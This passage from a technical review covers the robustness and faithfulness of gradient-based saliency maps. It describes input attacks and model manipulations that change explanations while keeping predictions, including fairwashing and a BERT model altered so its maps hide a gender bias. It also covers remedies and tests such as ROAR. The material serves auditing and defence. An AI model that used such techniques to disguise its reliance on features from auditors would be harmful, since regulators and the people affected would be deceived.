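C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply the activation function bends. The distance along the surface can be much longer than the straight-line distance. In the sine example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.00314) lie on the same contour and are 0.003 apart, but the contour between them is 0.02 long. Along that path, the gradient turns by 169 degrees.

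A small bound guarantees a stable map, but a large one doesn't prove that the map is unstable. For the two inputs above, the curvature reaches 10,000 and the bound is about 200, which is uninformative because two vectors of length one can't differ by more than 2. In a deep network, C comes from products of the weights' sizes across the layers, so it is likely to be large as well. The theorem also covers only the plain gradient, whereas the attack worked on all six methods.

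### Smoothing the ReLU

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to lower β. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced every ReLU with the softplus function when computing the map:

softplus(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βt))

Softplus is nearly a ReLU when β is large. Its second derivative at t = 0 is β/4, so a small β replaces the ReLU's kink with a gentle bend. "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" recommends a β of around 1. Lowering β recovered the original map from a manipulated image, both for gradient-based methods and for LRP. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed map were also much less successful.

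For a network with a single unit, the softplus gradient provably equals the average ReLU gradient over a bell-shaped distribution of noise. Replacing ReLU with softplus is then equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input, but needs only one forward and one backward pass. For deeper networks, experiments showed only that the two methods gave similar-looking maps and similar protection against manipulation.

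The drawback is that the map now shows the derivatives of a softplus network that nobody trained, while the classifier still makes its predictions with ReLUs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how different the two functions can be. They swapped softplus into a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into ten classes. The gradient became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance. A larger β would reduce accuracy less but also give less protection. They add that the benefit is unclear for vision transformers, which usually have smooth activation functions already.

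Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that, for small β, gradient maps resemble those of LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, all of which had failed Sixt and colleagues' test of the later layers. This resemblance is a good reason to run the weight randomization test on the smoothed gradient, though it does not prove that the smoothed gradient has the same defect.

### Fragile network or faulty method

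Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps before and after the attack differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the methods are broken. In both cases, a plain gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity to tiny changes around one input.

This defence is sound for the plain gradient, as the sine example confirms. The derivative of 10 accurately predicts the effect of changing x₂ by 0.00001, but it is useless for a change of 0.1. The clinician in the biopsy example needs to know what matters in the scan and in others like it, and a derivative at one point may not provide that information. The attacks are therefore evidence against a common use of the map, even though they reveal no error in its calculation.

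The maps from guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution can't be defended as accurate measurements of the network's sensitivity to its input, because they are not derivatives of the network's output.

If the fragility belongs to the network, training the network differently should reduce it. Several groups had noticed that networks trained to withstand attacks on their predictions have cleaner gradient maps. Etmann and colleagues explained this for a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x. Its robustness at x is the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

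robustness = |w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cosine of the angle between x and w|

The gradient is w, so for images of a given length, a more robust classifier has a gradient that looks more like the image. To test this beyond linear models, they trained networks with penalties of varying strength on the size of the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment between gradient and image. On MNIST, alignment rose, then levelled off.

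For single ImageNet photographs, though, robustness and alignment had no visible correlation, so a clear map doesn't show that the prediction for that photograph is robust. The absolute value in the alignment formula also hides the sign of the inner product of image and gradient. In the ImageNet model examined, this product was negative about as often as positive, so the gradient was about as likely to point towards the photograph's negative as towards the photograph.

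Guided backpropagation alters the backpropagation rule in a way that makes its maps resemble the input even when the network is random, so the resemblance was evidence against the method. In a robust network, the saliency map is still the true derivative, so its resemblance to the input reflects how the output changes. But this doesn't prove that the highlighted features are the right ones.

Part of the cleaner look follows directly from the training method. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attacker has altered to raise the loss. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, showed what this does when each pixel may move by at most ε:

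loss at the worst altered image ≈ loss at x + ε · Σ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

The worst alteration moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the loss increases by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Training to reduce this sum pushes many derivatives towards zero and leaves a sparse map. This changes the network rather than the definition of the map, which Gong and colleagues count as an advantage over cleaning up a map afterwards. But because the training directly favours sparse maps, a sparse map is weak evidence that the network has come to rely on features that people would recognise.

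In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that their gradients matched clear-looking target maps. The networks became more robust to attacks on their predictions. However, the target maps came from adversarially trained networks, and the procedure also made the gradients smaller. It improved robustness more than shrinking the gradients alone did, so the direction of the gradient seems to matter too.

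### Stability in recent tests

Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked the maps themselves and compared several ways of training a ResNet-50. To score sensitivity, they scaled the plain gradient maps from before and after an attack to length one and took the length of their difference, with a small penalty for any change in the output.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
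| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Mehrpanah and colleagues favour the larger learning rate because it needs no extra computation, whereas the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. They argue that it works because training with large steps cannot settle where the loss is sharply curved in the weights. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that less curvature in the weights also means less curvature in the input.

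These results support Ghorbani and colleagues' diagnosis, because the first four rows used the same method and architecture and differed only in training. The exact figures are less certain because scores varied widely between images, with a reported spread of 0.5 around the 0.61. The attack also took only 10 steps, compared with 300 for Ghorbani and colleagues and at least 500 for most of the attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues, so a longer attack might do better against every version.

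*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a way to certify maps, which guarantees that no change to the input within a given distance can alter them. But a map that was the same for every image would also be perfectly stable, so faithfulness needs a separate test.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that comparing the saliency maps of images that merely look alike confuses weaknesses of the saliency method with those of the network, which may treat such images quite differently. They therefore trained a generator for each image to produce variants that keep the predicted class and have a similar logit. When they used these variants to measure robustness, the methods ranked in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks. Under an older measure based on nearby training images, however, integrated gradients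 ranked last on a well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on a badly trained one.

SmoothGrad was the second most stable method, ahead of integrated gradients and gradient times input, but it was the least faithful. Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing random sets of pixels with a baseline and checking whether the fall in the logit matched the sum of those pixels' attributions. This test somewhat favours integrated gradients, because completeness guarantees a match when every pixel is replaced by the method's own baseline.

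Kiourti and colleagues found that integrated gradients had low stability, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues found it the hardest method to attack. The two tests hold different things fixed. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately allowed large differences in the logit, up to 5 in the examples they show. By completeness, the sum of the attributions from integrated gradients must change by exactly as much as the logit. The stability score counts this change as instability, although a map that didn't reflect it would be wrong.

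## Changes to the model that alter its maps but not its predictions

Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups altered the photograph and left the network alone. Whoever builds a network can do the reverse and change its weights so that ordinary inputs get the same predictions as before but different maps. Predictions constrain gradients less than one might expect, and the remaining freedom depends on what the old and new networks have to agree on:

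| What the two networks share | How their gradients can still differ |
|---|---|
| The predicted label, for every possible input | In any way, except close to the boundary between classes |
| The class probabilities, for every possible input | By one vector at each input, the same for every logit |
| The outputs, but only for realistic inputs | In every direction that leads away from realistic inputs |

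Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved the result in the first row for classifiers that choose between two classes by the sign of a score. They take any unrelated function that is bounded and continuous, raise it by a constant where the original classifier's label is positive, and lower it by a constant where that label is negative. The new classifier gives the same labels, but its gradients are those of the unrelated function, except in a narrow band where the score has to cross zero.

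### Adding one function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the probabilities stay the same when every logit gains the same function g of the input, not just the same constant:

probability of class i = exp(Sᵢ + g) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ + g) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

gradient of the new logit = gradient of Sᵢ + gradient of g

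The factor exp(g) cancels in the probabilities, but the gradient of g appears in every map. Take a network with two inputs and the logits 2x₁ and 0, and let g = −2x₁ + 5x₂:

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 2x₁ | 5x₂ |
| Logit of class 2 | 0 | −2x₁ + 5x₂ |
| Probability of class 1 at (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of class 1's logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
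| Gradient of class 1's logit minus class 2's | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The prediction depends only on x₁ in both networks, yet the second network's map for class 1 assigns all the importance to x₂. An occlusion test that measures the logit is misleading in the same way, because setting x₁ to zero leaves the new logit at 5 even though the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.5. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise scoring such tests by probabilities or accuracy.

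Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, without changing its predictions. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The change required no training, and further training would not remove it, because the prediction error does not depend on the added term.

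The maps' move to the corner is puzzling because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before it weights the feature maps. By the usual formula, the added term should brighten every region with strong activations. Lerma and Lucas may have used a version without the averaging. The vulnerability doesn't depend on this detail, since the added term would also change the map under the usual formula.

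The remedy is to explain a quantity in which g cancels. One is the difference between two logits, as in the last row of the table. Another is the log-probability of class c:

gradient of log p_c = gradient of S_c − Σₖ pₖ · gradient of Sₖ

The probabilities sum to one, so g's gradient cancels. But the log-probability's gradient is close to zero when the network is confident. In the example, its derivative with respect to x₁ is 0.24 at x₁ = 1 and about 0.0001 at x₁ = 5. The difference of logits has a derivative of 2 at both points, but using it requires choosing a class to compare with, and the map then explains only why the network scored one class above the other.

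For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows what changing from logits to probabilities does. Before the final ReLU, the map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit maps:

map of p_c = p_c · Σₖ pₖ · (map of S_c − map of Sₖ)

This subtracts whatever the classes have in common, including g. Still, probabilities aren't always the better choice for an unaltered network. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports better results with probabilities for Grad-CAM and related methods, better results with logits for methods that integrate gradients, and no stable pattern for other gradient methods. Grad-CAM may produce similar maps with log-probabilities and probabilities, as it mostly did in preliminary tests for *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*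 (2023).

The remedy removes only terms that all the logits share. Adding the sine wave from the earlier example, 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂), to the first logit alone changes the probability by at most 0.0025, but the gradient of the difference of logits then includes the wave's steep derivative. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example for the training loss. The remedy also does not help when the old and new networks agree only on realistic inputs.

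### Directions that the data never take

Photographs of clothes occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. Training fits the network's outputs on that part, which determines how the output changes from one realistic picture to the next but not how it changes in directions that lead away from realistic pictures. A gradient map includes those directions too.

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank. Its classifier scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled between 0 and 1), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 · income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision.

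| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient, after | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Gradient times input for a man with income 0.5, before | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gradient times input for the same man, after | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 |
| Projected gradient, before and after | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Gender's share of the plain gradient, in absolute values, falls from 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The gradient-times-input scores add up to 0.95 before and after the change, so a completeness check would not reveal it. In this linear model, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it is equally misleading.

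Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data that lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions in a space of D features. For any target map, there is a function with the same outputs on the surface whose gradient comes close to the target:

mean squared difference from the target map ≤ d/D

This assumes that both maps are scaled so that no two entries differ by more than 1. For Fashion MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, they estimated the surface with 30 dimensions, so the bound is about 0.04. The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given design can compute it or that training will find it.

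To address that gap, they retrained networks to keep their outputs but produce maps that all showed the number 42. The SSIM between the new maps and the target was about 0.8. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The manipulation worked on LRP, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

As a repair, Anders and colleagues propose projecting the map onto the directions of the data. If q₁ to q_d are perpendicular directions of length one along the surface at x, then:

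projected map = Σᵢ (qᵢ · gradient) · qᵢ

Two functions that agree everywhere on the surface also have the same derivatives along it, so their projected gradients are identical. For the bank's two classifiers, both projected gradients are (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Projected maps were also much harder to manipulate when the researchers attacked them directly. However, the directions along the surface are hard to find. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 has too few close neighbours for this, so they trained a separate network to estimate the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

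The projection also changes what the map means. Taxes and income always move together among real applicants, so the projection gives taxes a score of 0.034 even though the original classifier had no weight on taxes. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) examines the idea that maps explain more the better they align with the data's directions. In the bank example, a perfectly aligned map correctly shows how decisions vary among applicants but not which inputs the formula uses.

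### Altered image classifiers and language models

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that such changes are possible in full-sized classifiers. In one experiment, they retrained three ImageNet networks so that Grad-CAM would highlight the frame of every picture, and tested them on photographs that they had not used for the retraining:

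| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps moved to the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 82% |

Heo and colleagues set the threshold for a successful move by looking at examples, so the last column is approximate. Across all their manipulations, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points. In ResNet-50, they also swapped the Grad-CAM maps of the "elephant" and "fire engine" classes in at least three quarters of 200 composite test images, but the swap almost never worked in DenseNet-121.

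A retrained network might have begun to rely on different pixels, in which case the new map would be correct. To check this for one altered DenseNet-121, Heo and colleagues disturbed pixels in the order given by the old map and in the order given by the new one. Following the old map's order harmed the predictions of the original and altered networks about equally. Following the new map's order did less harm than a random order, so the new map did not correctly show which pixels the altered network relied on.

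Grad-CAM had passed the weight randomization test, so passing that test does not protect a method against this kind of manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could make its maps look convincingly wrong only by reducing the model's top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

With language models, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, lost even less accuracy. They merged BERT with a small network that hardly affects the output but has steep gradients for irrelevant words. In one version, the maps were meant to highlight the first word of the text. The table gives the percentage of texts in which that word ranked highest, before and after the merger:

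| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

Accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points on any task. Another version, which highlighted common words such as "the", lost 3.6 points in question answering but less than one point on the other tasks. For sentiment and sentence pairs, the merged and original models made the same prediction in 98 to 99 per cent of cases.

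The biographies show how someone could use this to hide a bias. Wang and colleagues had skewed the training data so that the classifier would rely on gender. In the original model's gradient maps, pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15 per cent above the average word, but after the merger they scored 56 per cent below it. These maps use the gradient of the loss, which is the negative log-probability, so the remedy for the logit shift would not have helped.

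Wang and colleagues say integrated gradients resists the manipulation because it gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. But the plain gradient has this property too. A likelier reason is that the added network's output rises and falls steeply within a narrow range, so its gradients largely cancel along the path from the baseline. The protection is also limited. When Wang and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier to have small gradients before merging it with the added network, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48 per cent of texts.

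### When the supplier has an interest in the result

Heo and colleagues describe a developer who finds that an income predictor relies on race and, instead of fixing the problem, retrains the model to produce harmless-looking maps before submitting it to a regulator. The regulator can't compare the model with its original version, and an accuracy test would not reveal the change. A reassuring map from such a developer is therefore very weak evidence of fairness. A map that highlights race deserves more attention because the developer had no motive to plant it, but it still needs checking.

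Inspecting the weights may not help either, because a developer can shuffle the merged model's weights to hide its two parts, as Wang and colleagues note. Retraining might remove the manipulation, but it would also change the model under investigation, so a different map afterwards would prove little. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to use several methods that work as differently as possible.

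Methods that only query the model can also be manipulated. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack on LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by altering the input and observing the output. The attacker's model detects the artificial inputs and returns harmless outputs for them, while still discriminating against real people. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that, in a replication of this attack, a measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This result is encouraging but covers only one known attack, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing in general.

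When an auditor suspects bias, it is better to test the model's decisions directly on realistic cases. Changing only the gender of one of the bank's applicants moves the score by 1.8 in both the honest and the manipulated classifier. This test works because the altered applicant is still realistic. Raising income by 0.01 without adjusting taxes moves the manipulated classifier's score by 4, which should make the auditor suspicious but does not show how the bank treats real applicants.

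### When nobody has tampered with the network

Lerma and Lucas warn that the same term could also appear in every logit by accident, because training does not penalise it. A short calculation suggests that this term will usually be small in a classifier with many classes. In plain gradient descent, the corrections to the logits for each example add up to zero, so the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes keeps its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, the average logit then depends on the image only through averages of 1,000 random weights, and each average is about 1/32 the size of a single weight. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately can change this sum, but the logit shift is still mainly a danger in models from someone with a motive to add it.

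In any network, the parts of the gradient that point away from the data can change without changing the predictions on the data. Anders and colleagues think training sets these parts more or less at random, which would explain why their maps looked less noisy after projection removed them.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why ordinary gradient maps show any recognisable structure if they could be arbitrary. They proposed reading exp(Sᵢ(x)) as proportional to how common the picture x is among pictures of class i. On this reading, the gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of the class, and its structure depends on how well the logits fit the distribution of real pictures. When they trained networks on CIFAR-100 to improve this fit, the gradient maps became clearer, but accuracy fell by almost 6 points. When they made the fit worse, the maps became noisier.

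Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy an ordinary network kept. It kept more with maps from the networks with improved fit than with its own. This supports their hypothesis only weakly, because one network's map is unlikely to be the best account of what another network relies on. Maps may score well on this test just because they locate the object. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid gradients of logits, or at least to use networks trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

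Small differences in training can also change which features a map highlights. Black and colleagues trained credit-risk models on the German Credit data set, varying only the random seed or a single training example. Models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) describes similar differences between seeds in gradient maps for film reviews and diabetes records.

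Each map may correctly describe its own network, so these disagreements don't show that any of the maps is wrong. But a bank that retrains its model could give the same applicant different reasons for the same refusal. Black and colleagues found that combining several models roughly doubled the agreement between maps on average. This makes the reasons more consistent but doesn't test whether they are faithful.

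## Whether saliency maps find the features a model uses

Saliency maps can agree with one another, or pass a randomization test, and still highlight pixels that the network didn't use. To check whether the network uses the highlighted features, researchers remove those features and measure how much its performance drops, or they build datasets in which they know which features a network has to use.

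### How an occlusion test works

An occlusion test ranks the patches of an image by their scores in the saliency map, covers them one by one from highest to lowest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve, with a smaller area being better. The test can also run in reverse, restoring the highest-ranked patches first to an empty image, and then a larger area is better.

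The order in which a test removes features can hide which ones a network uses. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat if either ear is visible. Covering the first ear doesn't change the classifier's confidence, so that ear appears useless, and covering the second then causes the entire drop. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection for any function in which either of two features is enough.

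A larger problem is that pictures with many pixels greyed out are unlike the network's training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.5 per cent. So most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, and only a small part from lost information.

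### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues made retraining part of the test and called it ROAR, for remove and retrain. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the result, and measured its accuracy. They trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they also removed pixels at random and pixels that a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector, ranked highest. A map that finds informative pixels should lower accuracy more than either control. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the accuracies in per cent were:

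| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance over the copies. Both did much better than the random ranking. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random, with small exceptions for guided backpropagation when only 10 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

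This result, often quoted as proof that the three methods are useless, depends on the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so a pixel that strongly lowered the class score came last. If four pixels have the scores −3, −1, 0.5 and 2, removing the top half leaves the pixel with the strongest influence in place. With ordinary SmoothGrad, for example, the network still reached 65.0 per cent accuracy on Birdsnap, a data set of bird species, after losing the 90 per cent of pixels ranked highest. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. That is still a poor result, since a random ranking uses no information about the network.

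Retraining also replaces the network under study with a different one. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature x₁, although x₂ would serve equally well. A correct map highlights x₁, but when x₁ is removed, a retrained model uses x₂ instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues had already conceded that redundant features can cause this. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the original network used the removed pixels, but that the result is ambiguous if accuracy doesn't fall. To detect redundant features, they removed pixels in several steps and looked for a sudden drop in accuracy.

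They also supported retraining with a controlled test on artificial data, in which only four of the 16 features were informative. They removed the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the removed features had been informative. With retraining, it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

### Why blurred maps score better

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed this but left the reason for future work. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area alone has a large effect on accuracy. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds in the CUB-200 data set. With 90 per cent of the area gone, the retrained network reached 62 per cent accuracy when single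 pixels were removed and 5 per cent when a rectangle was removed. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the pixels left after scattered removal still give a coarse picture of the whole image, while a rectangle removes the whole bird.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps with a filter that used neither the image nor the network. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 150 of 162 comparisons across three data sets. Some of the differences were small. The blurred maps also scored better in 154 of 162 comparisons under ROAD, a variant of the test meant to remove such side effects.

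Blurring may improve the results partly because it averages away noise, which makes the information already in a map easier to use, as it did for SmoothGrad. But this defense of the test can't explain the rectangle's result, because the rectangle contains no information about the network.

In a small example from Song and colleagues, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the value of the first. One map tracks which pixel a given model relies on, and another always ranks the first pixel highest, regardless of the model. The second map scores better because removing the first pixel removes all information about the label. The test therefore measures how much the removed pixels reveal about the label in the data, which may differ from how much the model used them.

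The shape of the hole does not explain all of VarGrad's lead. With half the pixels removed, accuracy was 33 per cent for VarGrad on Birdsnap and 28 per cent for the random rectangle on CUB-200. With a tenth removed, VarGrad cut accuracy from 67 to 42 per cent, while accuracy with the rectangle was still 66 per cent. The comparison is rough because the data sets and training differ, but it suggests that VarGrad does find the bird, which is easier than finding the markings a network uses to tell species apart.

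Grad-CAM's results need the same caution. In a retraining test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while accuracy held until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation chose them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports similar results. But the 2021 paper also reports that a competing method performed like Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed.

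### Objects pasted into scenes

Planting a feature in the images avoids both the grey holes and the retraining. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly without the objects, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent, so its saliency maps should give the objects little weight.

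Nobody knows exactly how much weight is right, so Yang and Kim relied on comparisons:

- Between the two networks, the score of the object should be higher for the one that names objects. Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast of the saliency maps. Guided backpropagation hardly changed in a related series of networks, and the edges of the dog stayed visible throughout.
- Within the scene network, the dog should score lower than the piece of scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often.
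- They also adjusted a dog-like pattern until adding it barely moved any logit. The score of that region should then stay within 10 per cent of its earlier value. For most methods it rose by more than that in over 80 per cent of images, and again Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

Integrated gradients did badly on the dog that doesn't affect the logits, and Yang and Kim attribute this to the method's multiplication by the input. Their scoring may also have contributed, because they kept only positive scores. A pattern can have no effect on the logits because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Integrated gradients would report both, so dropping the negative scores would make the dog look important.

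The plain gradient did well on the comparison within one network but badly on the comparison between two networks. The first comparison counts only how often the dog scores lower than the scenery, so a method can pass even if the difference is too small for a viewer to see.

In further experiments, Yang and Kim pasted the dog into only some of the scene classes. This made the dog a clue to the label, so they expected maps to give it more weight. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could still have relied on the scenery alone. Yang and Kim confirmed that removing the dog reduced accuracy, and that the reduction was smaller when the dog was more common. This answers much of the objection for their networks.

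### Making the planted feature indispensable

To force a network to use the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random. Then they altered every picture that had been given one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others as they were. Nothing in the original photographs predicts the new labels, so a network that does well on new images must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 had a test accuracy above 95 per cent.

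They scored each map by the share of its total that fell inside the altered region:

share inside the region = Σ |score|, over pixels in the region / Σ |score|, over all pixels

For networks this accurate, the share should be close to 100 per cent. None of the five methods, which included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, came close to that consistently. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its total inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture on average. A map of random numbers would have 40 per cent of its total there.

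Of these tests, this one has the cleanest ground truth, but its score heavily penalizes faint noise. Suppose a watermark covers 1 per cent of the picture and each of its pixels scores 20 times as high as a pixel elsewhere. A viewer would see it at once, yet its share of the total score is only 20/(20 + 99), or 17 per cent. A low share therefore doesn't always mean that the map would be unhelpful to a user.

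### Gradients on blocks that carry no signal

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the basic assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They began with a version of remove and retrain that compares both ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR = accuracy after retraining on the top k per cent of pixels − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k per cent

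A random ranking scores zero on average. The score was negative for ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for telling the classes apart than those with the largest. The score was positive for networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks.

The shape of the mask could account for part of the negative result, since scattered pixels preserve more of a picture than clustered ones. The more important evidence comes from data in which Shah and colleagues knew which block determined the label. Each image in their BlockMNIST data set has two blocks, one above the other. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other holds the same square pattern in every image. The digit is on top in half the images and on the bottom in the rest. The networks reached 99.99 per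 cent accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted the square as well as the digit, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient marks places where a digit appears in other images, even though the current image has no digit there. When they kept the digit at the top of every image, the leakage stopped and the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved that, for a simplified data set and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could be.

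Five positions are enough to see why, and also why robustness helps. Let the signal be a 1 or a −1 at one of five positions, with zeros elsewhere. One classifier adds up the five values. Another ignores any value smaller than 0.5:

S = Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.5)]

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the two compare as follows:

| | Plain sum | Sum with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.5 |
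| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Score after an attacker lowers every value by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.15 |

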